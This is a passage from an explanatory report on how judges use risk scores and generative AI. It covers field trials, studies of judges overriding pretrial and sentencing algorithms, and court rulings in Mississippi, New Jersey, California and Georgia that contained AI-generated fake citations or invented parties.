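Another limitation is that the measure counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have missed court on a signature bond, even if that person pays the bail and misses court anyway.

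### The recommendation without a judge

The formula never decided a case alone in the trial, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could still calculate limits on how well it would have done. Where the judge and the formula agree, they make the same errors, so only the disagreements are uncertain. For missed hearings and new violent offences, the formula alone would have been wrong significantly more often than the judges, whether or not the judges had the PSA. It would have set cash bail in about 36% of cases, compared with the judges' 25%, and many of those defendants would have done well on a signature bond. A large language model also did worse than the judges.

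This supports keeping a judge in Dane County, but it is weaker evidence against risk scores in general. Part of the harshness may come from the local formula that turns scores into recommendations, and a county can change the formula's cut-offs. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) uses data from the same experiment to look for better scoring and recommendation rules that are as easy to inspect as the current ones. The comparison also depends on ℓ, because a court that thinks a mistaken release is much worse than a needless cash bail would object less to a harsh formula.

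### Why the trial does not show that judges catch wrong scores

The trial did not test whether judges filter out bad scores, so the unchanged error rate and judges' frequent disagreement with the recommendations do not show that they do. The researchers planted no wrong scores, and they defined errors by how defendants behaved or would have behaved, not by whether staff had answered the nine questions correctly.

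Scoring errors could also be too rare to affect the average. If 5% of the 948 scored cases contained a wrong answer, and the mistake changed the recommendation in a quarter of those, about 12 cases would be affected. The overall error rate would differ by at most 1.3 percentage points between judges catching all 12 and catching none, and a trial of this size could easily miss that difference.

Judges who received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) departed from the recommendation in 232 cases and were more lenient than it advised in 162 of them. A judge who generally prefers signature bonds would produce the same pattern without noticing any errors in the records.

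Planting errors in real bail hearings would be hard to defend, because someone could go to jail over a score that researchers knew to be wrong. In a safer design, a second person would rescore a sample of cases from the records after the hearings. Researchers could then estimate how often judges reject recommendations based on wrong scores and how often they reject those based on correct ones.

The trial's design may have affected the judges' decisions. A judge who gets used to the PSA's reasoning might start applying it in cases without a PSA report, which would make the two groups of cases look more similar than they should. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that one case's report did not affect decisions in other cases, and they limited the data to first arrests to make this assumption more plausible. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) uses the Dane County trial to argue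 that judges' response to a score can depend on choices the experimenters make. Judges elsewhere, who receive a score in every case, might therefore respond differently.

### Law students with an AI assistant

No published trial appears to have given sitting judges generative AI output with planted errors and counted how many they found. One trial reported in 2026 measured whether law students caught an AI system's mistakes. Another, reported the same year, involved sitting judges but did not measure whether they caught mistakes.

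Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied debt cases in Los Angeles. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff because the defendant has not responded, and only 6% of defendants in these cases respond. Court staff therefore have to find any defects themselves, in about four minutes per case. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment and found that 4% had defects serious enough to rule out such a judgment.

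The team built an assistant on a commercial language model, GPT-4.1. For each legal requirement, it retrieves the most relevant pages of the file and extracts quotations from them. Software then discards any quotation that does not appear in the file. The model uses the remaining quotations to recommend "satisfied" or "not satisfied", and the user can open the quoted page. The software check prevents invented quotations, but it does not guarantee that the assistant found the right page. The assistant retrieves only four or ten pages at a time, from files that average about 55 pages. The researchers report that it rarely missed relevant pages during development.

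After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed real case files, some with the assistant and some without. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took about a quarter less time. Averaged over the seven requirements, the published accuracy figures imply these error rates:

| Reviewer | Share of requirements judged wrongly |
|---|---|
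| Students alone | 11.6% |
| Assistant alone | 7.3% |
| Students with the assistant | 6.3% |

Student review thus reduced the assistant's error rate by about one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. If they had caught exactly half, about 3.7 points of error would have remained, and the other 2.6 points of the final error would have come from students rejecting correct recommendations. If they caught more than half, they must have introduced more than 2.6 points of error themselves. Reviewers who catch most mistakes can therefore still offset much of that benefit by rejecting correct recommendations.

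Students also accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students had judged correctly, even though the assistant showed its sources. There were only a few such cases per requirement, but they occurred across the requirements.

Most of the gain over unaided students came from fewer false alarms about valid filings. The detection rates imply that unaided students found 67 of 89 defects, while those with the assistant found 75. Six of the eight extra defects concerned one requirement, that the plaintiff must not request more than in the original complaint. Students with the assistant found one fewer defect involving the debtor's address. The answer key for each case was the majority vote of three trained law students, so some apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements.

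The students were new to the task, whereas court staff often have months of experience. The students also had up to ten minutes per case and a checklist, which the court does not normally use. With four minutes, unaided reviewers would probably miss more, which would make the assistant more useful. But reviewers with the assistant would have less time to open the quoted pages and might accept more of its mistakes.

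In an earlier trial, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) gave 206 law students legal complaints with AI-generated highlighting or summaries. According to Worledge and colleagues, highlighting cut the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. The kind of help may matter because highlighting and quotations direct the reader to the original text, whereas a summary can replace it.

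### Sitting judges in Pakistan

The largest experiment with judges took place in Pakistan's trial courts. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the country's judicial academy to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot that searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes and uses footnotes to cite the passages it retrieves. They randomly divided 1,559 judges into three groups. One group of 1,197 judges received the chatbot and training in using it, including how to check for invented citations. Another 180 received the chatbot and a general course on law and technology, and 182 took only the general course.

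Training greatly increased use. Judges with the specific training sent about 212 prompts each, compared with about 25 for those with access and the general course. They also asked fewer open-ended legal questions, which are more likely to produce hallucinations, and more often asked for help improving or summarising text. The training may have reduced errors by steering judges away from risky uses, whether or not it made them better at spotting wrong answers.

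In a district where about 20% of judges had received the chatbot and specific training in the first wave, courts resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. This result is less certain than the findings on use because it comes from comparing districts by their share of first-wave judges. Judges had volunteered for the programme, so districts with more enthusiastic judges could differ in other ways that explain the increase. Mehmood and colleagues found that the districts were similar before the trial, which makes this less likely.

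Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases did not rise, and may have fallen slightly. This suggests that obvious mistakes did not become more common, but litigants can appeal against an error only after noticing it, and omissions from a summary are hard to notice. It was also too early to measure how often higher courts overturned the rulings.

The researchers had a language model compare rulings that each judge wrote before and after the experiment began, based on clarity, legal reasoning and how well they presented the facts. The model rated the later ruling higher in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the chatbot and specific training, and in 42% for judges without the chatbot. Two Pakistani lawyers who checked a sample agreed with the model's ratings 71% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (73%). The model did not check rulings against the case file, so a well-written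 ruling based on a faulty summary could still score highly.

In nearly 60% of the prompts in the chat logs, judges asked for an explanation of law, procedure or legal concepts. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided on the content and wanted help writing or editing it. In another fifth, the judge asked the chatbot to assess which decision was right, supply the reasoning or write an order with little input. The platform recorded logins and conversations, but not whether a judge opened the cited rulings or compared the answer with the case file before using it.

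## Studies of courts that introduced risk scores

A field trial can show how judges respond to a new tool, but courts that adopt one may use it for decades. Studies of such courts cover longer periods and far more cases than the Dane County trial. Judges in these studies were not randomly assigned to see scores, so researchers have had to compare years, judges or groups of defendants.

### Kentucky's short-lived change

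Kentucky passed a law making pretrial risk assessment mandatory. Stevenson studied the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, at a time when there was virtually no evidence on how such tools affected incarceration, crime or racial disparities. In the first months under the law, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). The increase was larger among people the tool rated as low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared. Stevenson told the outlet that judges "were going back to their prior ways."

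An opinion article in The Hill reports that risk assessment helped reduce pretrial detention dramatically in New Jersey, but that detention rose in Lucas County, Ohio, after the county adopted a risk assessment tool.

A tool's effect also depends on whether it gives judges a recommendation as well as a prediction. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommending lenient bail increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, so 50 lenient decisions per 100 such cases would become 65 to 70. In *Who decides?*, an article on bail decisions in Kentucky, McKay (2025) notes that the recommendations had this effect even though the predictions stayed the same.

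Albright suggests that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging for the judge. A judge who releases someone on the tool's advice can point to that advice if the person commits a crime. Judges may therefore follow a recommendation without believing it is more accurate than their own view.

### Who gained from departures in Virginia

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free up prison beds, the state also aimed to keep 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison, and in July 2002 it introduced a risk score statewide to identify them. The score used facts such as age, gender, criminal record, employment and marital status. If a defendant scored below a cutoff, the cover sheet of the sentencing papers showed a tick next to "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", but the judge could ignore the recommendation.

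Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants who scored just below the cutoff for recommending an alternative punishment with those just above it. The two groups were almost equally risky, so the recommendation probably explains any difference in their sentences. Defendants who just qualified for it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Still, fewer than half of all defendants with the recommendation received an alternative punishment.

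The researchers estimated the overall effect by comparing how sentences changed for defendants who were eligible for the score and for those who were not. If the incarceration rate had fallen by five percentage points in both groups, they would not have attributed the drop to the tool. They found no net effect on incarceration or sentence length for nonviolent offenders, because longer sentences for high scorers offset shorter ones for low scorers. This shift should have reduced reoffending if the scores had helped judges identify the riskiest people, but there was no robust evidence that it did. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

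Age is part of the explanation. Young defendants tend to get high scores because youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The table shows how much the tool worsened outcomes for young defendants relative to older ones, and how much it would have if judges had always followed it.

| Change for young defendants relative to older ones | Estimated actual effect | Simulated effect if judges had always complied |
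|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | +4 percentage points | +15 percentage points |
| Sentence length | +12% | +53% |

Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that risk scores changed racial disparities statewide, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence length for black defendants. Disparities grew in the courts where the scores seemed to have the most influence. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with black defendants who had the same score.

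A judge can defend leniency towards a 19-year-old by arguing that young people are less culpable, but it is much harder to justify treating black and white defendants differently when they have the same score. Both patterns appear in the data as overrides, and both can occur without the judge having found a mistake in the score.

The tool for sex offenders could only raise the recommended maximum sentence, but after Virginia introduced it, sentences for rape became shorter on average. In interviews, many judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they suffer more if someone they release reoffends than if they lock up someone who would not have reoffended. A low score may have given judges political cover to be more lenient, much as Albright suggests for bail recommendations.

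Prosecutors also influenced these results. Most felony convictions in Virginia follow a guilty plea, and the prosecution and defense often agree on a specific sentence when they already know the score. Some apparent departures by judges may therefore be part of a plea bargain. *Judging Risk*, which combined Virginia sentencing data with a survey of judges, found that judges varied widely in how much they relied on the scores and were divided in their opinions of them.

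### Missing outcomes and mixed aims

The selective label problem arises again when researchers try to count a judge's mistakes, because they cannot see how detained defendants would have behaved. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of 100 defendants and detains 40, and 12 of the 60 (20%) miss court. If the detained defendants would have missed court at the same rate, 8 of them would have done so, and the judge detained 32 people needlessly. But the judge may have detained those 40 because of something the records leave out, such as a plan to leave the state. From the records alone, researchers cannot rule out that all 40 would have missed court, or that none would.

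Researchers can narrow this range if the court assigns cases to judges roughly at random. Suppose a more lenient colleague handles 100 similar defendants and releases 80, of whom 20 miss court, a failure rate of 25%. That is 5 points higher than the strict judge's failure rate, for a release rate 20 points higher. If this trend continued, a judge who released everyone would have a failure rate of 30%. About 30 of the strict judge's 100 defendants would then have missed court, including 18 of the 40 in detention, so the judge would have detained 22 people needlessly, not 32. The step from an 80% to a 100% release rate is an extrapolation, and it is more reliable in courts where some judges release nearly everyone.

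Another obstacle is that judges have aims other than predicting risk. Suppose a judge sentences two men for the same offence. One is 19 and has a 50% chance of reoffending, and the other is 45 and has a 25% chance. The judge sends only the older man to prison because he seems more culpable. A researcher who treats the sentences as predictions would conclude that the judge thought the older man was more likely to reoffend, although the judge may have estimated both risks correctly. This is less of a problem for bail decisions where judges must by law consider only whether the defendant will miss court or be arrested again.

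Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) studied bail decisions and used the random assignment of cases to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. They simulated what would have happened if a machine-learning model had decided whom to release. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the model could have cut crime, measured mainly as missed hearings, by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. Judges had released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%.

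These figures are for a court in which the model replaces the judge, but judges in Kentucky and Virginia often did not follow their tools. Stevenson and Doleac also suspect that judges are reluctant to jail young people even at the bail stage, regardless of the law. If so, some of the decisions that Kleinberg and colleagues counted as prediction errors were deliberate, and the possible gains are smaller.

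A meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues (2019) combined 22 observational studies. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, risk assessment tools were associated with an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration and 0.85 for reoffending. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, and the ratio compares the odds with and without the tool. For example, if 40% of defendants were incarcerated and 30% reoffended without the tool, these ratios would correspond to about 30% and 27% with it.

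Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small, but a drop from 40% to 30% would matter a great deal to a jail. A bigger problem is that the tools may not have caused the reductions. Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence as low because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. For example, if a court adopts a score and relaxes its bail rules in the same year, researchers who compare outcomes before and after may attribute the effect of the new rules to the score.

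### How judges' overrides turned out

The most detailed study of overrides is *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023). It analysed 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool gave each defendant one score for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest, and recommended either release or detention.

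The tool recommended detention in about 16% of cases, and judges released 54% of those defendants. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing, including people who did not pay the bail the judge had set. In every 1,000 cases, judges thus went against the tool's recommendation by releasing roughly 86 people and detaining about 100.

The researchers wanted to measure how well judges predicted misconduct, which they defined as a missed hearing or a new arrest before the case ended. A lenient judge's defendants might commit more misconduct simply because more of them were free, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 80% of defendants with a rule that released the 80% with the lowest scores. The court assigned judges to cases almost at random within each shift, which let the researchers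 estimate the missing outcomes much as in the example of the strict judge.

An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the remaining 10% did better. On average, judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, but the standard error is 14 points, so the true share could be much lower or higher.

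Different aims do not seem to explain the judges' poor results. The pattern was similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only violent offences. They also repeated the analysis within groups defined by race, age, education and the seriousness of the charge. A judge who released risky young people out of mercy should still have done well among defendants of similar age, but in every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

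In this city, though, judges had little chance to learn anything the tool had missed. They generally decided from a written report before speaking to the defendant or the lawyers, then announced the decision in a video hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes. A lawyer who could prove that the defendant had missed an earlier hearing because they were in another county's jail would have spoken only after the judge had decided. The study is strong evidence against overrides based on a quick reading of a report, but weaker evidence against overrides by judges who hear the defence first.

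### What the better judges noticed

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a higher-skill and a lower-skill group. The two groups overrode the tool about equally often, and they used the facts that went into the score, such as prior arrests, in nearly the same way. They differed in how they used information that the tool ignored.

The report told judges whether the defendant had a telephone number and where he lived. Lower-skill judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or who lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more willing to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or whose reports noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to the community, even though these facts did predict misconduct.

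Lower-skill judges also reacted more to news about other defendants. After someone on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, these judges' release rate in unrelated cases fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The higher-skill judges' release rate did not detectably change. The arrest provided almost no information about the defendants in the later cases, and misconduct did not fall noticeably after judges became stricter.

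The groups also set different conditions for release. At the same risk score, higher-skill judges were 9.9 percentage points less likely to set money bail, 9.3 points more likely to impose conditions related to drugs or alcohol, and 12.8 points more likely to order supervision. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the higher-skill ones placed less weight on race and more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. If treatment or supervision helped defendants stay out of trouble, some of these judges' success may come from preventing misconduct rather than predicting it.

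Experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict which judges were in the higher-skill group, though former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in it. A judge counts as higher-skill if the estimated probability that they did worse than the algorithm is below 90%, so some members of the group probably did do worse. The estimates are too imprecise to rate most judges individually, but the differences between judges were not just luck. If a judge's first half of cases predicted a result one percentage point worse than the algorithm's, their result in the second half was about 0.7 points worse.

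Angelova and colleagues suggest that the algorithm include the facts skilled judges use, and that judges get regular feedback on the people they released who then got into trouble. Judges would learn more if the feedback also covered people who stayed out of trouble, because hearing only about failures could make them stricter without making them more accurate.

### Whether judges rely on scores too much

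Dyevre and Shahvaroughi argue that judges do not rely too heavily on risk scores, citing frequent overrides and the tool's declining influence in Virginia. The study of the mid-Atlantic city supports them in one respect, since most judges there would have seen less misconduct by defendants if they had followed the algorithm more closely.

But frequent overrides do not show that judges catch a tool's errors, since many of the recommendations they reject may be right. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges' override rates had no statistically significant relationship with their performance. None of these studies checked whether staff had correctly entered the facts behind the scores, so they cannot show how often judges caught data-entry errors.

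Judges may also agree with a tool for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain. Their behaviour returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, found that the judges cited scores selectively to justify punitive pretrial decisions. If a judge has already decided to detain someone and then cites a high score, the case counts as agreement even though the score did not affect the decision. In the Dane County trial, judges' decisions also often matched recommendations they had never seen.

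The cutoffs provide better evidence of influence, because people just on either side of a cutoff are nearly alike. In the mid-Atlantic city, the release rate dropped by almost 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention. In Virginia, the tick on the cover sheet changed the chance of incarceration by 6 percentage points. A tiny difference in risk cannot explain either change, so some judges must have been responding to the recommendation itself. Most decisions near the cutoffs would have been the same with either recommendation, which fits Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's view that judges do not follow the tools automatically.

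However, their conclusion covers judges, not the staff who advise them. Dutch probation workers agreed with OxRec in 78% of cases, and some said it could settle their doubts. In the mid-Atlantic city, pretrial officers recommended departing from the tool in only about 8% of cases, whereas judges departed from it in 18%. Neither figure proves automation bias, and the American officers could recommend an override only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. Still, the Dutch workers' accounts are a warning sign of such bias, and studies of judges would miss it.

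A score can therefore affect a ruling even if the judge ignores it. If a probation worker adopts a wrong score and the judge trusts the worker's advice, the error affects the ruling even though the worker seems to have assessed the case independently. The judge may also treat the matching score and advice as two separate reasons for the same decision.

An override does not prove that the judge thought independently. In the mid-Atlantic city, defendants whom judges detained against the tool's advice were more likely to have a report in which a pretrial officer recommended overriding it. Some of those judges may have followed the officer instead of the algorithm.

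## AI errors found in judges' rulings, and what judges report about their use of AI

Faulty rulings can be better evidence than chat logs of whether judges check AI output, because lawyers, journalists and appeal courts can sometimes trace a false statement to the person who introduced it. In some US cases, judges' staff introduced the false material, and in others the parties or their lawyers did.

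### A Mississippi order with invented plaintiffs

In June 2025, teachers, parents and students sued in federal court to block House Bill 1193, a Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and colleges. On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, which suspended enforcement while the court considered the matter further.

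A law clerk had used Perplexity, a generative AI tool, to help draft the order. Wingate (2025) later wrote in a letter to the administrative office of the federal courts that the clerk used it to "synthesize publicly available information on the docket", the court's record of the case. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including a cite-checking tool, but this early draft was entered on the docket without that review.

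Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, describes what an appeal court later found wrong with the order:

- It named 11 people and organisations as plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case.
- It listed two officials as defendants in roles in which nobody had sued them.
- It claimed, without evidence, that the law had already led three colleges or universities to cancel DEI programmes.
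- It attributed four phrases to the law, including "institutional bias", that do not appear in it.
- It cited declarations, which are written witness statements, from four people who do not appear in the record.

According to Mississippi Today, one of the false plaintiffs was the Mississippi Library Association, which had no case before the court. A tool that checks legal citations would not have caught an invented plaintiff or witness. But anyone who compared the order with the complaint, the statute and the list of filings could have found most of these errors, and the state's lawyers did so within two days.

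They reported the errors on 22 July, and the court replaced the order the next day. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the court told both sides that the original had contained "clerical errors referencing improper parties and factual allegations". The new version was still dated 20 July, and the original was no longer on the public docket. The state asked the court to restore the original and explain what had gone wrong. Wingate refused on 1 August, according to the ABA Journal article *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*.

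Wingate gave his reasons only after Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to ask whether AI had played a role. He replied that he had removed the original order because people, including litigants without lawyers, might otherwise cite it. That concern is sensible, but the court could have marked the order as superseded and left it visible, as the state had requested. The docket recorded that the court had replaced the order, but a member of the public who opened the new version could not see what had changed.

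### The false citation that survived the correction

The corrected order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a nonexistent case presented as a 1974 federal appeals court decision. Mississippi Today publicly questioned the citation that month. In August, Wingate issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law while the lawsuit continues. The ruling, *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi, 2025), found that House Bill 1193 conflicted with the First Amendment. It also incorporated the corrected order by reference, including the false citation.

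Wingate said that a draft had skipped review. This may explain the first order, but it does not explain why *Cousins* remained in a version the court issued after lawyers had warned it about false material. Whoever corrected the order seems to have fixed the errors on the state's list without checking the rest. Wingate's letter, written three months after the newspaper's report, does not mention *Cousins*.

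The citation came up again at the appeal hearing on 31 August 2026, more than 13 months after the correction. According to an extract from the appeal ruling in HotAir's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), the judges discovered the problem at that hearing. If so, a published newspaper report had not been enough to alert the court that could remedy the error.

### Why the appeal court replaced the judge

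*Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban* (Vance and Bose, 2026) reported that Mississippi wanted a different judge, partly because of the AI errors. Before the hearing, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state, told lawyers for both sides to prepare to discuss reassigning the case, according to MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use*. At the hearing, Judge Jerry Smith asked whether anyone could be confident that the invented names and statements in the original judge's ruling "didn't infect his ultimate reasoning" (Legal Tech Monitor, *5th Circuit weighs reassignment after judge used AI to draft ruling*, 2026).

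On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit vacated the preliminary injunction and ordered the district court to assign the case to another judge. Smith applied a test with three factors, which National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026) quotes at length:

1. The first factor is whether the original judge would have substantial difficulty setting aside views based on mistaken findings. Smith thought Wingate would, because he had cut the invented facts without explaining why the order should stand without them. The embarrassment might also tempt him to prove that his first conclusion had been right.
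2. The second concerns the appearance of justice. Smith wrote that sending the case back to the same judge would lower public esteem for the courts.
3. The third weighs the benefit of a new judge against the duplicated work. Smith considered the benefit greater, partly because his opinion clarified the law for the next judge and the earlier proceedings were already wasted.

The AI errors were only one reason for the reversal. Smith also found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedents and accepted the plaintiffs' claims while barely considering the state's arguments. Smith suggested that an "AI agent" might have produced the poor legal analysis, but judges also make such mistakes without AI, and Wingate had admitted to AI use only in the July draft. The case therefore does not show how an appeal court would treat an AI hallucination in an otherwise sound ruling.

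Judge Catharina Haynes endorsed only the result, joining just the last paragraph of Smith's opinion, which vacated the injunction and reassigned the case.

The court imposed no sanction on Wingate and did not decide whether the law is constitutional. The law's challengers lost their protection, although Wingate's chambers had introduced the errors. The blocked parts of the law would take effect seven days after the deadline for requesting a rehearing, or after the court denied such a request, according to *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal*, an Associated Press report in Boston 25 News.

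### A withdrawn ruling in New Jersey

ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation* reported that Wingate withdrew his first order on the same day that Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew a ruling in an unrelated case. In that ruling, issued on 30 June 2025, Neals had refused to dismiss a class action against the pharmaceutical company CorMedix.

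Neals (2025) later explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without telling anyone. Both the judge's chambers and the law school had rules against using generative AI to research or draft rulings. As in Mississippi, an early draft had reached the docket without going through the usual review.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* lists three kinds of error in a ruling by Judge Neals. The ruling misquoted the defendants, attributed quotations to earlier decisions that did not contain them, and stated that courts had refused to dismiss lawsuits that they had dismissed. Checking that the cited cases existed would not have revealed these errors. The reversed outcomes were especially serious because Neals was himself deciding whether to dismiss a lawsuit.

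CorMedix's lawyers pointed out the mistakes on 22 July, 22 days after the ruling. In late August Neals issued a corrected opinion that again refused to dismiss the suit, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. He explained in a footnote that the court had inadvertently issued a preliminary draft and then withdrawn it. The footnote was clearer than a new order with the old date, but it did not mention AI.

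### The two judges' explanations

Wingate and Neals wrote to the administrative office a day apart, and some sentences in their letters are almost identical. Both describe "an early draft that had not gone through the standard review process" and say it should never have reached the docket. The letters may still be accurate, but they support each other less than two independently written accounts would.

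Neither judge explained how an unreviewed draft reached the docket or said whether he had read it beforehand. A judge who had not read it would have issued a ruling in his name without reviewing the text, which is a different failure from automation bias. In the error formula, d, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches, would then have been zero, however skilled or sceptical the judge was.

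Neals had banned AI for research and drafting, but only verbally, and he put the ban in writing afterwards. Wingate did not mention any earlier ban. He now has a second law clerk review each draft and requires printouts of all cited cases. Nobody could have printed *Cousins*, so requiring printouts should catch similar citations in future. To catch an invented plaintiff, the second clerk would also need to compare the draft with the case file.

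Wingate insisted that the mistakes had not affected his core legal reasoning, and both judges reached the same result after making corrections. This is weak evidence that the errors were harmless. Having published a decision can bias a judge toward reaching the same result again, and changing the outcome would mean admitting that the false material had mattered. A judge who had never seen the faulty draft could better test whether the errors affected the result, and the Mississippi case now has such a judge.

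### When the false citation comes from a party

Judges can also adopt false citations without using AI themselves. The California Court of Appeal's *In re the Domestic Partnership of Torres Campos and Munoz* (2026) traces how two fictitious cases made their way into a family court's order about a dog called Kyra:

1. A blogger's article on Reddit described *Marriage of Twigg* as a landmark California decision on emotional well-being in custody disputes. No such case exists.
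2. A paralegal friend sent the article to Leslie Munoz, whose former partner, Joan Pablo Torres Campos, wanted shared custody of the dog. Munoz cited *Twigg* in a declaration. Her lawyer and cousin, Roxanne Bonar, cited it in a letter to the other side, along with a non-existent 1995 case called *Marriage of Teegarden*.
3. Torres replied to the declaration without pointing out that *Twigg* was fictitious.
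4. In September 2024 a commissioner, acting as a temporary judge, heard the case and rejected Torres's request. She told his lawyer to write up the decision. The lawyer's draft cited both cases, and the commissioner approved it.
5. Torres appealed, and Bonar cited the cases again. When his side finally objected that they were invented, she called the accusation baseless and supplied a date and further references for *Twigg*, which were also false. She admitted that the case did not exist only after the appeal court told her to produce a copy.

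The original source of *Twigg* is unknown, so it may not have been an AI hallucination. Bonar conceded that she might have gotten some of the false information from AI tools.

Looking up the reference for *Twigg* would have exposed it at once, because it leads to a criminal case unrelated to custody. *Teegarden* was slightly harder to catch because a real case of that name exists, though it dates from 1986 and concerns financial support for a disabled husband. Someone who searched only for the name could have found that case and assumed the year in the citation was a typing error, which is what Bonar told the appeal court.

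Several people in the dog case repeated the citations without independently checking them, and the citations gained credibility each time they appeared in another document. Bonar said she had assumed that someone had already checked them because they were in the court's official record. *Citation Laundering* (Mixon, 2026) describes how fake cases gain legitimacy by passing through real legal documents. A wrong risk score can gain credibility in the same way when a probation worker repeats it to a judge.

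The appeal court held that relying on fictitious cases is an abuse of discretion, which would normally justify reversing the decision. But Torres had forfeited the right to complain because his own lawyer had drafted the order and never objected to the citations, so the order stood. The court fined Bonar $5,000, according to Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* (2026).

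Nimat Shahid, a litigant in Georgia, had more success. She wanted to reopen her divorce because she said she had not received proper notice of it. Her husband's lawyer cited fictitious cases in opposing her petition, and the trial court included two of them in its order rejecting it, according to *Georgia court confronts lawyer's apparent use of AI* (Freed, 2025). The appeals court vacated the order and sent the case back for a new hearing in *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025). The husband's lawyer had to pay a $2,500 penalty after submitting 15 citations, 11 of them fabricated, according to Legal AI Governance's *Shahid v. Esaam*.

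The California judges cited the Georgia decision as an example of how fake cases can prevent meaningful review on appeal. An appeal court normally reads the cited decisions to judge whether the lower court applied them correctly, which it cannot do if they do not exist. Both lower courts had relied on invented law, but Torres and Shahid got different results. Torres lost because of his lawyer's conduct, not because the false cases influenced the ruling less. The right to a remedy can therefore depend on whether a party's lawyer notices the error before the judge signs the order.

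Pointing out a fictitious case in time does not always stop a judge from relying on it. In *H.C. v. Contreras*, decided in May 2026, a California judge relied on one even though the opposing lawyer had "directly and swiftly pointed the errors out", according to Volokh (2026) in *California Judge "Cited and Relied on a Fictitious Case" Submitted by Lawyer*.

The table sets out how each error came to light.

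| Ruling | Who introduced the false material | Who noticed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi, first order | Law clerk using Perplexity | State's lawyers, within 2 days | Court replaced the order |
| Mississippi, corrected order | Not established | Journalists within days, appeal judges after 13 months | Injunction vacated, partly for other reasons, and a new judge |
| New Jersey | Intern using ChatGPT | Company's lawyers, after 22 days | Ruling withdrawn, same result reissued |
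| California, dog custody | Munoz and her lawyer | Torres's side, during the appeal | Order stands, $5,000 fine |
| Georgia | Husband's lawyer | Came to light during the appeal | Order vacated, $2,500 penalty |

A ruling can also reveal AI use without containing a false citation. In 2025, an appeal court in Argentina's Chubut province annulled a criminal conviction after finding that the judgment still contained a chatbot's line offering text ready to copy and paste. If the trial judge had deleted that line, the parties might never have known that a chatbot had helped write the ruling.

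### What surveys can and cannot measure

These cases show that judges and their staff use generative AI, but not how many do. In a Northwestern University survey of 112 federal judges, over 60% had used AI, and 22% used it weekly or daily.

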